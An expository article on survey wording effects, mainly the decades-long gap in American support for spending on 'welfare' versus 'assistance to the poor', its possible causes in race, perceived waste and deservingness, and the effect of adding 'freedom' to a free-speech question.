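The 1989 General Social Survey is a useful test of all these explanations. It produced a gap of 13 points on interracial marriage but only 1 point on a speech by an admitted communist.

Tone alone does not explain this well, because "forbid" should sound equally harsh in both cases. Rugg's idea about civil liberties does not explain it well either, since banning a speech threatens a liberty at least as obviously as banning a marriage does. Holleman and colleagues suggest that negative wording may matter less when people already dislike something, because they react to it in an extreme way with either verb. That could apply to a communist speaker in 1989, but it should also apply to speeches against democracy in 1940 and speeches promoting racism in New Zealand, and both of those produced large gaps.

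The best fit is a difference in how people translate one attitude into two answers. Suppose everyone has some degree of opposition, x. People say no to "allow" once x passes a point a, but say yes to "forbid" only once it passes a higher point f. Then

gap = share of people with x between a and f.

Some people who will neither forbid nor allow something may be indifferent to it, as Hippler and Schwarz thought. Others may be mildly opposed but entirely sure of their view, which would explain why Krosnick and Schuman found a gap between answers to the "forbid" and "allow" wordings among people who were very certain.

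On this reading, about a third of Americans opposed the communist's speech strongly enough to pass both points, and hardly anyone fell between them. On interracial marriage, 19% would have passed both points and another 13% only the lower one. Indifference could also explain the contrast if few Americans were indifferent to communists, but it does not easily explain the 1983 respondents who were certain of their views.

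However, this explanation was fitted to the results after the fact. Frankovic's figures do not show how strongly people opposed the speech or the marriages, and without that information one can explain any gap by supposing that more or fewer people stood in the middle. Studies in which more people would forbid something than would refuse to allow it are also hard to explain, because the gap can become negative only if point f falls below point a. The vagueness that Holleman found in "allow" might let point a move from topic to topic, but then researchers would have to measure both points separately for each issue before they could predict the gap.

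## "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in the General Social Survey

The share of Americans who want more spending is about 44 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare". This gap is at least twice the usual forbid–allow asymmetry and must have a different cause. People with moderate opinions may avoid saying yes to either "forbid" or "allow", but both versions of the spending question offer the same answers, and "too little" means support for more spending in each.

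The General Social Survey has asked Americans about national spending since 1973. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) gives the full text of the questions. Interviewers begin, "We are faced with many problems in this country ..." They then say they will name some of these problems and ask whether the country spends too much, too little, or about the right amount on each. They end the original list of eleven items by asking, "Are we spending too much, too little, or about the right amount on welfare?"

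### Three versions in 1984, two since

The original list mixed bare labels, such as "Foreign aid", with phrases that described a goal, such as "Halting the rising crime rate". In 1984 NORC, the research organization at the University of Chicago that runs the survey, tested whether this wording affected answers. It gave a random third of the sample the original list, another third a list of bare labels, and the last third a list in which every item described a goal. The item about the poor was worded "Welfare" in the first list, "Assistance to the poor" in the second and "Caring for the poor" in the third. These versions are labeled NATFARE, NATFAREY and NATFAREZ in the data files.

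Tom W. Smith, who helped direct the survey, published the first results for these items. Among people with an opinion, 24.6% said the country spent too little on welfare, compared with 64.0% for assistance to the poor and 69.3% for caring for the poor. Few people avoided the question; the codebook entry for the "caring" version (*natfarez*) lists 8 who didn't know and 473 who gave an opinion.

"Caring" drew 5 points more support than "assistance", but with fewer than 500 people per version, that difference is under two standard errors and may be due to chance. Support for both phrases was higher than for "welfare" by about 40 points or more, so replacing "welfare" mattered much more than which of the two phrases replaced it.

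NORC dropped the "caring" version after 1984. Since 1985 it has asked one random half of the sample about "welfare" and the other half about "assistance to the poor". In 1985, 19.3% of the "welfare" half and 64.7% of the other half said "too little". The standard error of that 45-point gap is about 2.3 points.

### Polls by other organizations since 1968

A gap this large could be a quirk of one questionnaire, so Smith collected polls from several organizations that had asked about both welfare and the poor (*That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, 1987).

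| Year | More for the poor | More for welfare | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 61% | 32% | 29 |
| 1972 | 62% | 22% | 40 |
| 1976 | 51% | 11.5% | 39.5 |
| 1982 | 59% | 25% | 34 |
| 1984, "caring for the poor" | 69.3% | 24.6% | 44.7 |
| 1984, "assistance to the poor" | 64.0% | 24.6% | 39.4 |
| 1985 | 64.7% | 19.3% | 45.4 |

The average gap is 39 points. The last three rows come from the General Social Survey, and the four earlier polls alone average about 36 points. Some of their questions asked about "people on welfare" instead of "welfare", and some asked whether the government should do more rather than spend more. The gap appeared despite these differences, so the wording of any one questionnaire is unlikely to be the cause.

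In the 1976 poll, the figures for the poor and for welfare both rest on 951 people, apparently the same ones. If so, at least 39.5% of them wanted more for the poor but not for welfare, which a split ballot could not have shown. Giving both answers in the same interview suggests that many people see no contradiction between them.

In Smith's collection, support for helping the unemployed was always higher than support for welfare, by an average of 12 points, but support for food stamps was no higher than support for welfare. Food stamps go to people with low incomes, so a programme that helps the poor can still be unpopular when a question mentions it by name.

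The contrast extends to opinions about people. In the American National Election Studies of the 1970s and 1980s, respondents rated people on welfare an average of 19.5 degrees lower than poor people on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. They were also about 25 percentage points more likely to say that people on welfare had too much influence than to say that poor people did.

### The gap from 1984 to 2018

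Smith's 2006 report covers 15 surveys and about 29,300 people. In every survey, "welfare" drew far less support than "assistance to the poor". The gap in the share saying "too little" was being spent ranged from 38.3 points in 1984 to 46.8 in 1987, and was 43.7 points with all the surveys combined. Smith found no statistically significant change over time.

Most of the year-to-year variation in the gap looks like sampling error. The average survey asked just under 1,000 people each version, so a single year's gap has a standard error of about 2 points. Even if the true gap never changed, the largest and smallest gaps in fifteen such surveys would typically differ by about 7 points, compared with the 8.5 points observed here.

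Smith and Son (2019) give results for seven more surveys in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*. The gaps below come from subtracting their percentages.

| Survey | "Too little": welfare | "Too little": poor | Gap | "Too much": welfare | "Too much": poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4% | 63.2% | 38.8 | 39.8% | 11.3% | 28.5 |
| 1990 | 24.4% | 68.7% | 44.3 | 38.4% | 6.7% | 31.7 |
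| 1994 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 46.2 | 62.4% | 15.5% | 46.9 |
| 1996 | 15.3% | 55.1% | 39.8 | 58.1% | 18.6% | 39.5 |
| 2000 | 20.8% | 64.3% | 43.5 | 39.3% | 11.5% | 27.8 |
| 2008 | 25.4% | 70.2% | 44.8 | 38.2% | 8.1% | 30.1 |
| 2014 | 19.8% | 63.6% | 43.8 | 50.6% | 12.1% | 38.5 |
| 2016 | 22.3% | 71.9% | 49.6 | 43.7% | 6.7% | 37.0 |
| 2018 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 49.6 | 38.9% | 7.2% | 31.7 |

These figures exclude people who answered "don't know", while Smith's 2006 report includes them. For the 15 surveys that both cover, Smith and Son's gaps are about 1 point wider on average, so a difference of that size between the two series isn't meaningful. It can still determine whether a result is reported as a majority. AP-NORC (2020), the polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, reports that 49% of Americans in 2014 thought the country spent too much on welfare, while Smith and Son report 50.6%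 for the same survey.

From 2006 to 2014 the "too little" gap stayed between 43.8 and 44.8 points. It then rose to 49.6 in both 2016 and 2018, the highest values in the series. With about 1,000 people per version, the average gap in those two surveys is about three standard errors above the average in the previous five. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the evidence against it would be stronger if someone had predicted the rise. Support for spending grew under both names between 2014 and 2018, by 10 points for assistance to the poor and 4 for welfare.

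The gap between the two wordings is far less stable for "too much" answers. It grew from 31.7 points in 1990 to 46.9 in 1994, then fell to 27.8 in 2000. Even with only 700 people per version, the 19-point drop between 1994 and 2000 would be about six standard errors. Smith grouped the answers in several ways and found no significant change, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The wording effect looks constant mainly because researchers usually report the "too little" share.

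Between 1990 and 1994, the share of respondents saying "too little" was spent fell by about 10 points on both versions of the question. The share saying "too much" rose by 24 points for "welfare" and 9 points for "assistance to the poor". Smith and Son attribute part of the later recovery in support for welfare to the reforms of the mid-1990s.

Despite these differences, the results from the two versions mostly move in the same direction over time. Across all 22 surveys from 1984 to 2018, the two "too little" series correlate at about 0.75, and both show support falling in the mid-1990s and recovering afterwards. The level of support, however, depends on the wording. In 2018 assistance to the poor ranked second among the public's spending priorities, while welfare ranked second from last, ahead of only foreign aid.

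### The change of interview mode

Smith and Son's figures end just before the survey changed its method. According to NORC, interviewers could not safely visit people at home in 2020, so the 2021 survey became a web questionnaire with some telephone interviews. From 2022, NORC combined several survey modes. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* describes further experiments in 2024 with the layout of web questions, including grids.

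The two wordings can still be compared within a year, as long as NORC still assigns them at random, but the break complicates comparisons with 2018. Without an interviewer, some people may find it easier to say that the country spends too much on the poor, which would narrow the gap. People who read a list on a screen may also compare its items in a way that listeners cannot. The gap in a later survey could therefore differ from 49.6 points because of the new mode, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

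PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* reports that roughly 6 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC in January 2025 that too little money goes to assistance to the poor. That is below the 73% of 2018, but the figures come from different surveys. Without a matching figure for "welfare," the 2025 poll can't be used to estimate the gap between the two wordings.

### The other ten items

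The experiment covers all eleven original items, so it also shows how unusual the welfare result is. In the table below, a positive gap means that more people said "too little" when they heard the original wording. The averages cover 1984 to 2004 and include people who answered "don't know." The 2018 gaps come from Smith and Son, who exclude those people and give separate results by wording for only five items.

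| Original wording | Alternative | Average gap | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 | +33.0 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 | +15.3 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 | +8.4 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 | +5.1 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 | |
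| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | +0.3 | |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 | |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 | |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 | |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | −4.0 | |
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 | −49.6 |

For half of the items, rewording changed the result by 4 points or less in either direction. Rewording a randomly chosen spending question would usually have changed the result by less than many pollsters' margin of error. The welfare item is famous because its effect is extreme, so it is a poor guide to how much an ordinary rewording matters.

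The text of Smith's 2006 report contradicts its table on two items. The text gives education as +4.0, but the difference in the table is negative in all 15 surveys, and the yearly values average −3.9. The text gives foreign aid as −0.7, which is the figure for defence. The table gives foreign aid as +0.3, which is consistent with the yearly values, positive in 11 of the 15 surveys.

Kenneth Rasinski analysed the early experiments in 1989 and found that phrases that promise a result generally attract more support than bare labels. The correct figure of −4.0 makes education an exception, since people were more willing to spend on "education" than on "improving the nation's education system". A figure of +4.0 would wrongly make education fit the pattern.

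Some of the tiny gaps, including the one for foreign aid, are statistically significant. Smith's test compares all four answers ("too little", "about right", "too much" and "don't know"), so it can detect a difference even where the "too little" shares are nearly equal.

The table also rules out the explanation that "assistance to the poor" scored higher than "welfare" because Americans like the word "assistance". NORC used "assistance to" in three other alternative wordings, which scored 26 points lower for big cities, 7 points lower for blacks, and about the same for foreign aid. The 44-point difference must come from something about "welfare", something about "the poor", or both.

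The wording gap changed significantly over time for three items. The advantage of "dealing with drug addiction" disappeared in 1990 and 1991 and then returned at a lower level. The gap for big cities was widest in the mid-1990s. The crime gap shrank after 1994, to 4.6 points in 2004. Smith suggested, but could not test, that people had noticed that crime was falling and no longer accepted the word "rising".

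Later surveys make the crime result harder to explain. By 2018 the gap had grown to 15.3 points. Support for spending on "law enforcement" was the same as in 2004, at 54%, while support for "halting the rising crime rate" had climbed from 58% to 69%. Smith's suggestion could still be right if more people had come to believe that crime was rising again, but supporting it would require evidence about those beliefs.

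### "Government welfare" and "government assistance"

YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) appears to contradict forty years of results. In an online survey of about 1,100 American citizens, a random half saw the word "welfare" in every question, and the other half saw "assistance". YouGov found no significant difference between the two groups' answers and combined them for its report.

One question asked whether various groups currently receive too much, the right amount or not enough government "welfare" or, in the other wording, government "assistance". The share answering "not enough" for unemployed people was 38% with "welfare" and 41% with "assistance". The figures were 37% and 39% for students, and 21% and 24% for immigrants.

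With about 555 people per version, and allowing for YouGov's weighting, the standard error of a difference between the versions is about 3.5 points. The 3-point difference for unemployed people is therefore compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 4 points in favour of "welfare" to 10 in favour of "assistance". The experiment could easily have missed a small wording effect, but not one of 40 points.

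YouGov changed one noun and kept the recipients the same, so both halves of the sample knew who was getting the money. The General Social Survey, by contrast, replaces "welfare", which names no recipients, with "assistance to the poor", which both changes the noun and adds a sympathetic group.

The questions differ too. The General Social Survey asks whether "we" are spending too much or too little on one of the country's problems, without mentioning the government. YouGov asked how much the government provides to particular people, put "government" before both nouns, and offered "not sure" as an answer. It also drew its respondents from people who had signed up to take surveys, whereas NORC interviews a random sample. The sampling difference is unlikely to explain the result, because YouGov assigned the two nouns at random within its sample.

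The noun made no significant difference in YouGov's other questions either, including those that named no group, such as how many recipients claim benefits fraudulently and whether the programmes are well run. To many Americans, "government assistance" may be another name for welfare, with the same reputation. "Assistance to the poor" is less likely to make people think of a government office.

Naming the recipients probably matters as well. When the General Social Survey asked about welfare without mentioning who receives it, only 24% said that the country spent too little. When YouGov asked about "people who are poor", 56% of its full sample said they do not receive enough. Even if the "assistance" half of that sample had reached the 73% that the General Social Survey found for assistance to the poor in 2018, the "welfare" half would still have been at about 39%. YouGov found no significant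 difference between the halves, which implies that the "welfare" figure was much closer to 56%.

Two 1976 polls in Smith's collection point the other way. The question described "a welfare program to help low-income families", which combines the unpopular word "welfare" with recipients in need, yet only 25% and 29% wanted to increase it. People may have disliked the word more in 1976 than in 2024, or they may be more willing to agree that the poor get too little than to support a bigger programme.

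## Why "welfare" gets less support

People who want more money for "assistance to the poor" but not for "welfare" may be judging the same policy differently under each name, or they may be judging two different policies. Their answers are inconsistent only in the first case. Someone who associates "assistance to the poor" with homeless shelters and "welfare" with monthly cheques can consistently want more spending on shelters and less on cheques.

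Even if the two names overlap, people can also answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. A person may believe that the country spends too little on the poor overall but too much on one programme within that total. Unlike answers about "forbid" and "allow", these answers don't logically have to match, so it matters what respondents have in mind.

### Which programmes the two names bring to mind

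Many writers assume that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same thing. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), a statistical paper that uses General Social Survey data, describes the change in wording as "seemingly insubstantial". Di Carlo, in *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, assumes that they are the same and that the public fails to recognise this.

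Huber and Paris (2013), in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments*, examined programmatic equivalence, the assumption that respondents think of the same programmes whichever name they hear. According to Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, Huber and Paris argued that respondents perceive the policies behind the two terms differently.

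If Huber and Paris are right, the gap mixes the effect of the name with a real preference between programmes. Suppose 64% of people want more spent on "assistance to the poor" and 24% want more spent on "welfare". Suppose also that a neutral description of the programmes people file under "assistance" would get 60%, and a neutral description of those they file under "welfare" would get 35%. The 40-point gap then breaks down as

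(64 − 60) + (60 − 35) + (35 − 24) = 4 + 25 + 11.

In this invented case, 25 points of the 40-point gap come from a preference between programmes and 15 from the names. The usual experiment, a split ballot with two names, gives the 64 and the 24 but neither of the figures in between, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the label.

One could reply that the word itself causes these associations. People may dislike "welfare" and therefore apply the word to programmes they think badly of. The word would then be central to the explanation, but the answers would still not be inconsistent, because respondents would be judging different programmes.

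Other evidence also suggests that people think of different things when asked about "the poor" and about "welfare." In a 1987 pilot study, the American National Election Studies asked half the sample about the poor and the other half about welfare recipients, with about 210 people answering each version. Conover and Lowery report in *Pilot Study Questions on Welfare/poverty* that respondents generally thought more people were below the poverty line than on welfare. Those who thought there were many poor people tended to want more spent on the poor, but views on welfare spending were unrelated to how many people respondents thought received welfare.

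Food stamps also had low support in Smith's collection of polls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people merely dislike the word "welfare". If "assistance to the poor" mainly made people think of food stamps, it should have been unpopular too. People probably take the phrase to mean something vaguer or more appealing than the largest existing programmes.

The two names overlap in meaning, however. When YouGov asked in its split-ballot survey which forms of government support people had ever received, 30% picked food support, 29% picked health care and 9% picked cash. When shown a list, people evidently count a wide range of programmes under either name. The General Social Survey offers no such list, so its respondents may think of different things.

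The second reading therefore has better support. The gap doesn't show that the public contradicts itself, although the name "welfare" may still account for part of the difference. Either way, "welfare" puts people off, and researchers have looked for the reasons in race, waste and beliefs about who deserves help.

### Race

Gerald Wright argued in 1977 that "welfare" was a code word for racism. In the best-known account of this kind, *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), Martin Gilens argued that Americans are willing to help people they consider deserving, but that many white Americans picture welfare recipients as Black and believe the stereotype that Black people are lazy.

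*Why I Don't Hate Why Americans Hate Welfare*, an essay by a writer who thinks nobody deserves welfare, repeats some figures from Gilens's book. Of people who wrongly believed that most recipients were Black, 64% thought most people on welfare did not really need it, compared with 50% of those who knew that most were not Black. The difference fits Gilens's account, but half of the second group doubted recipients' need without holding the mistaken belief.

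Smith tested whether race explains the gap between the two names. He took 20 questions about race from the 1984 and 1985 General Social Surveys and measured how closely answers to them went with answers to each spending question. His measure was gamma, which compares pairs of respondents who differ on both questions. If C is the number of pairs in which the more racially tolerant person also wants more spending, and D is the number in which the less tolerant person does, then

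γ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no tendency either way. In 1984 the average gamma was 0.228 for "welfare" and 0.237 for "assistance to the poor", which means the more tolerant person wanted more spending in about 61% of pairs on the first question and 62% on the second. The 1985 averages were 0.254 and 0.246. Smith concluded that racial connotations do not explain the difference in support. He added that the results could mean both terms were racist code words, but he doubted it.

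Smith's result is strong evidence against the idea that "welfare" brings racial attitudes into a question that would otherwise be free of them, but it does not fully rule out race as a cause of the gap. Gamma measures how much tolerant and intolerant people differ in their support, so it could stay the same if "welfare" made nearly everyone think of Black recipients and lowered everyone's support.

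Gammas can also be equal even when the wording changes some groups' answers more than others'. The percentages below are invented, but their averages are close to the real ones for 1984.

| | "Too much": poor | "Too much": welfare | Rise (points) | "Too little": poor | "Too little": welfare | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tolerant half | 9% | 35% | 26 | 69% | 30% | 39 |
| Less tolerant half | 14% | 47% | 33 | 58% | 21% | 37 |

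Gamma is 0.22 for both names, but the word "welfare" moves the less tolerant half 7 points further towards "too much" than the more tolerant half. It moves the more tolerant half slightly further away from "too little". A researcher would therefore conclude that less tolerant people react more strongly to the word if they counted only "too much" answers, but not if they counted only "too little" answers.

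In Smith's data, the level of support changed but the racial association did not. Campaign advertising can have the opposite effect. The Society Pages describes a test of a welfare advertisement from Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. The advertisement did not appear to change people's overall view of whom his policies would help or hurt, but it made attitudes to Black people a stronger predictor of how they thought those policies would affect the poor, the middle class and African Americans.

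Americans who are not white also support "assistance to the poor" more than "welfare." Truthout's *Why People Love Assistance to the Poor but Hate Welfare*, which attributes the gap to racial attitudes, reports that 58% of white people in 2014 thought the country spent too much on welfare and 16% thought it spent too much on the poor. That is a gap of 42 points, compared with 38.5 for the whole public that year in Smith and Son's figures. If three quarters of the sample was white, the gap among everyone else was about 28 points. White hostility to Black recipients may widen the gap, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

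Americans have continued to associate welfare with Black recipients since the period Gilens wrote about. In *Americans Are Mistaken About Who Gets Welfare*, Delaney and Edwards-Levy describe a poll in which nearly two thirds of respondents thought that food stamp recipients were mostly Black or that as many were Black as white. Only 21% correctly said that more were white. Respondents gave similar estimates for welfare, so food stamps share welfare's racial image as well as its low support.

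*Race and redistribution in the US* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 9,775 participants. White participants initially estimated, on average, that 38% of welfare recipients were Black, when the true figure was about 21%. The researchers gave randomly chosen groups different information about the share of recipients who were Black or white, which let them estimate the causal effect of this belief on support for welfare. Believing that more recipients were Black lowered white participants' support.

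For some participants in the second experiment, the researchers varied only the order of the questions. White participants supported welfare less if they were first asked to estimate the racial composition of its recipients. The racial meaning of welfare therefore still affected opinion at the time of these experiments. But Akesson and colleagues varied information about race, not the name of the policy, so their results cannot show whether race lowers support for "welfare" more than for "assistance to the poor".

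### Waste and fraud

Smith instead favoured the explanation that "welfare" made people think of a wasteful programme that encouraged idleness, as in the phrases "welfare queen" and "welfare Cadillac". The survey had no direct question about waste in government, so he looked for indirect evidence.

One possible factor was how people felt about their own taxes. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare (γ = −0.186), but they were slightly more likely than others to favour more assistance to the poor (γ = 0.176). In 1985, the association with welfare was close to zero (γ = −0.003). Smith dismissed that year as an outlier because four of the six surveys he examined had a significant association, with an average of −0.125.

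Smith found a similar contrast among people who felt alienated from public life. In both 1984 and 1985, people who thought officials did not care about them tended to want more spending on the poor. For welfare, the relationship was negative in 1984 (−0.196) and weakly positive in 1985 (0.084). One would expect alienated people to favour both kinds of spending, because Americans on low incomes are more often alienated and have more to gain from help. Smith suggested that some alienated people saw welfare as waste rather than as a possible benefit to themselves.

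Neither sign is very direct, and both were weaker or absent in 1985. Later work on trust in government gives them some support. *SNAP judgments into the digital age*, a study of news coverage of food stamps, cites the political scientist Suzanne Mettler's finding that Americans who disliked the term "welfare" tended to distrust government policy in general, even if they had benefited from it. In the study's own analysis, conservative outlets tended to discuss food stamps in terms of fraud, eligibility and work requirements, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about hunger and poverty. People who follow different outlets may therefore learn different associations for the same programme.

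### Who deserves help

Many people would accept the cost of helping the poor if they thought the recipients had earned the help. Smith cites a 1968 Gallup poll in which 31.9% endorsed welfare payments of up to $3,200 for a family of four, while 77.2% approved of the government guaranteeing enough work for a family to earn up to the same amount. Providing jobs would hardly have been cheaper than sending cheques, yet it received 45 points more support, a difference as large as the usual gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

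Concern about waste could explain this result if people expected the jobs to produce something useful. More recent research described by UCLA Anderson Review makes that less likely, because people gave significant support to work programmes even when they were told the programmes were entirely wasteful. The same research found that people with more sympathy for hard workers were more likely to demand work requirements. They seem to want evidence of effort from recipients more than value for money.

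Researchers often divide judgments of deservingness into five criteria, as *Who deserves what and why during the COVID‐19 pandemic* does. People consider whether recipients control their own situation, have the right attitude, give something in return, belong to one's own group and are in need. Respondents can tell from the phrase "assistance to the poor" that recipients are in need, but "welfare" names only a programme, so they have to judge recipients' need and conduct from memory.

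In *Hate Welfare but Help the Poor* (2004), P. J. Henry, Christine Reyna and Bernard Weiner argued that welfare gets less support mainly because people are less willing to help those they blame for their situation, and the stereotype of people on welfare implies more blame than the stereotype of the poor. Consistent with this, about 57% of respondents in the 1987 pilot felt very or extremely sympathetic towards poor people, but only about 22% felt that way towards welfare recipients.

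Learning how hard it is to get benefits can also change these judgments. *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (2019) reports a survey experiment on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American programme of cash aid for poor families with children. People who learned about the burdens applicants face viewed the programme and its recipients more favourably, although the effect depended on the respondent's party. Some of the hostility to welfare may therefore rest on a belief that it is easy to get.

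The deservingness and race explanations overlap. A white respondent may judge recipients undeserving because he thinks they are Black and believes a stereotype about Black people's effort, which is how Gilens thought race worked. Someone who pictures white recipients may also judge them undeserving. Henry, Reyna and Weiner's account fits both cases because it requires only that people blame recipients for their situation. It also fits Smith's equal gammas, since beliefs about blame could lower support for welfare among tolerant and intolerant people alike. Of the three explanations, deservingness accounts for the most evidence, though no single experiment has measured how much of the gap each one explains.

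### Who reacts most strongly to the word

Donald Green and Holger Kern (2012) used the General Social Survey to estimate how the effect varies between people. Nobody answers both versions, so they trained a model on everyone's answers and characteristics using Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Such a model can predict each person's answer under "welfare" and under "assistance to the poor", and the difference estimates the wording effect for people like that respondent. Green and Kern found that the effect varied substantially and was larger among Republicans than among Democrats.

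Among Republicans, the word "welfare" raises the share who say the country spends "too much" by about 42 points, compared with 33 points among everyone else. Party itself accounts for only part of this 9-point difference, which shrinks by roughly half when analysts compare Republicans with other people of similar education, income, racial attitudes and so on. The effect is large in both groups, so dislike of "welfare" is not limited to Republicans.

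These figures count "too much" answers, and counting answers at the other end of the scale can give a different ranking. In Smith's 1984 data, party was more closely related to answers about assistance to the poor (γ = 0.331) than to answers about welfare (γ = 0.212). Suppose 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want more spending on the poor, while 28% and 20% want more on welfare. Those percentages give gammas close to Smith's, but the word "welfare" would lower support by 44 points among Democrats and only 37 among Republicans, because fewer Republicans support more spending on the poor to begin with.

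Conover and Lowery came to a different conclusion about party. After controlling for sympathy and other differences between respondents, they found that party and ideology helped predict views on welfare spending in their 1987 data, but not views on spending for the poor. They inferred that the word "welfare" makes people think in more partisan terms. Smith's samples were at least twice as large, but he compared simple associations without these controls, so the two results do not measure quite the same thing. On race, one pilot result is consistent with Smith's. Attitudes to the poor predicted support for spending on Black Americans better than attitudes to welfare did, which is hard to explain if "welfare" was the racial code word of the two.

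The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) applies several newer methods to the survey. In its combined model, political views were the most important predictor of how strongly a person would react to "welfare", and education and race also mattered. People who worked longer hours were less willing to support a programme called "welfare", which would fit the deservingness account if they resent paying for people who do not work. But these methods identify characteristics that help predict the reaction, which may not be the ones that cause it.

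### When researchers ask about race first

Albertson and Jessee tested the role of racial attitudes in August 2021 with 1,590 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace. They used a standard set of four questions on racial resentment, such as whether Black people would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. Half of the participants answered these before the spending question and half after it. The wording of the spending question, "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", was randomized separately.

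Question order matters for both methods and theory. If researchers ask about race first, they may bring it to mind and change how people react to the word "welfare". If they ask about race afterwards, the word might change those answers. Albertson and Jessee registered these two hypotheses and their analysis plan in advance.

"Too little" counts as −1, "about right" as 0 and "too much" as 1. Racial resentment runs from 0 to 1. The first row below and the results for "assistance to the poor" come from the online appendix to *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*. The other rows come from adding the appendix's coefficients.

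| | Race questions first | Spending question first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording effect, all participants | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Wording effect at the lowest resentment | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Wording effect at the highest resentment | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lowest to highest resentment, "assistance to the poor" | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Lowest to highest resentment, "welfare" | 1.72 | 1.58 |

The order of the questions did not significantly change the wording effect (p = .59). If "welfare" were unpopular mainly because it brings race to mind, asking everyone about race beforehand should have narrowed the gap between the two versions. Instead, the gap was slightly larger. This is only weak evidence against a racial explanation, because the margin of error includes a reduction of about 0.1, more than a third of the average effect. Participants also showed similar levels of racial resentment whichever version of the spending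 question they had just seen.

Resentful participants did react more strongly to "welfare". But resentment also strongly predicted opposition to "assistance to the poor", with an effect about three quarters or more as large as for "welfare". Smith's finding holds up in part almost forty years later, because most of the racial association is common to both names, though it was stronger for "welfare" here.

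Researchers cannot tell from the resentment scale whether the extra reaction to "welfare" comes from attitudes about race or from beliefs about deservingness. Someone who thinks all poor people should try harder may agree that Black people should, and would score as racially resentful on that question. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure beliefs about effort without mentioning race, then check whether resentment still predicts the reaction among people with the same beliefs.

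The wording effect in this experiment was also surprisingly small. On the same scoring, the 2018 General Social Survey gives an average of 0.15 for "welfare" and −0.66 for "assistance to the poor", a difference of 0.81. Albertson and Jessee found a difference of 0.27, a third of that. Their sample leaned left, with 55% Democrats and 31% Republicans, and answered online during the pandemic. Participants also saw the spending question on its own, not in a list of national problems. Any of these differences might have narrowed the gap, and the experiment cannot show which did.

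## Adding "freedom", a counterargument or a "don't know" option

Replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" may change what a question is about. Most choices in writing a questionnaire are smaller, and some make no difference. Silber and colleagues note that Americans' attitudes to abortion looked the same when Schuman and Presser replaced "abortion" with "end pregnancy". But adding the word "freedom", offering a "don't know" option, or mentioning both sides of an issue instead of one does change answers.

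### "Allowed to speak" and "allowed the freedom to speak"

In Schuman and Presser's 1974 telephone experiment, 65.8% of the 503 people who heard "allowed to speak" would permit a speech against religion, compared with 71.7% of the 487 who heard "allowed the freedom to speak". The 5.9-point gap is almost exactly two standard errors, so this experiment alone barely reached statistical significance.

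Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in 11 countries, using 13 probability samples (drawn at random from a population rather than from volunteers). The odds ratios in the table are calculated from their percentages, and the gaps from their unrounded figures where available.

| Country | Without "freedom" | With "freedom" | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | "Free" in the anthem |
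|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 79.3% | 85.1% | 5.8 | 1.49 | Yes |
| Germany (two samples) | 80.8% | 85.8% | 5.0 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 83.4% | 87.5% | 4.1 | 1.39 | Yes |
| Canada | 89.7% | 93.2% | 3.5 | 1.57 | Yes |
| United States (two samples) | 89.7% | 92.4% | 2.8 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Norway | 84.9% | 86.9% | 1.9 | 1.18 | No |
| Sweden | 94.2% | 95.4% | 1.2 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Denmark | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.5 | 1.08 | No |
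| Iceland | 90.5% | 90.3% | −0.1 | 0.98 | No |
| United Kingdom | 86.5% | 86.3% | −0.2 | 0.98 | No |
| France | 79.7% | 78.7% | −0.9 | 0.94 | No |

The effect was significant in the top five countries and not in the other six. Silber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test only for an effect in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the effect would still be significant at the 5% level in all five countries, although the p-value for one of the two American samples would rise from .051 to about .10.

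The American gap is half what it was in 1974, but support for the speech was already near 90% without the extra word, so it had little room to rise. Odds, the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, allow for this better than percentages do. In 1974 the word "freedom" raised the odds of permitting the speech from 1.92 to 2.53, a ratio of 1.32. Forty years later it raised them from 8.7 to 12.2, a ratio of 1.40. These ratios show no sign that the word has lost its effect on Americans.

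The choice of sample made more difference than the wording. When the question left out "freedom", 93.7% of an online Gallup panel would permit the speech, compared with 82.0% of a second online panel, whose members were given a computer and internet access if they had none. That difference of almost 12 points is about four times the wording effect.

### How much a country values freedom

Silber and colleagues think the word works by reminding people of a value, which makes a difference only if they hold that value. They tested this with the European Social Survey, which asks people how much they resemble someone who "likes to be free and not depend on others". The answers run from 0 to 1. Their model predicts the size of the wording effect in each country:

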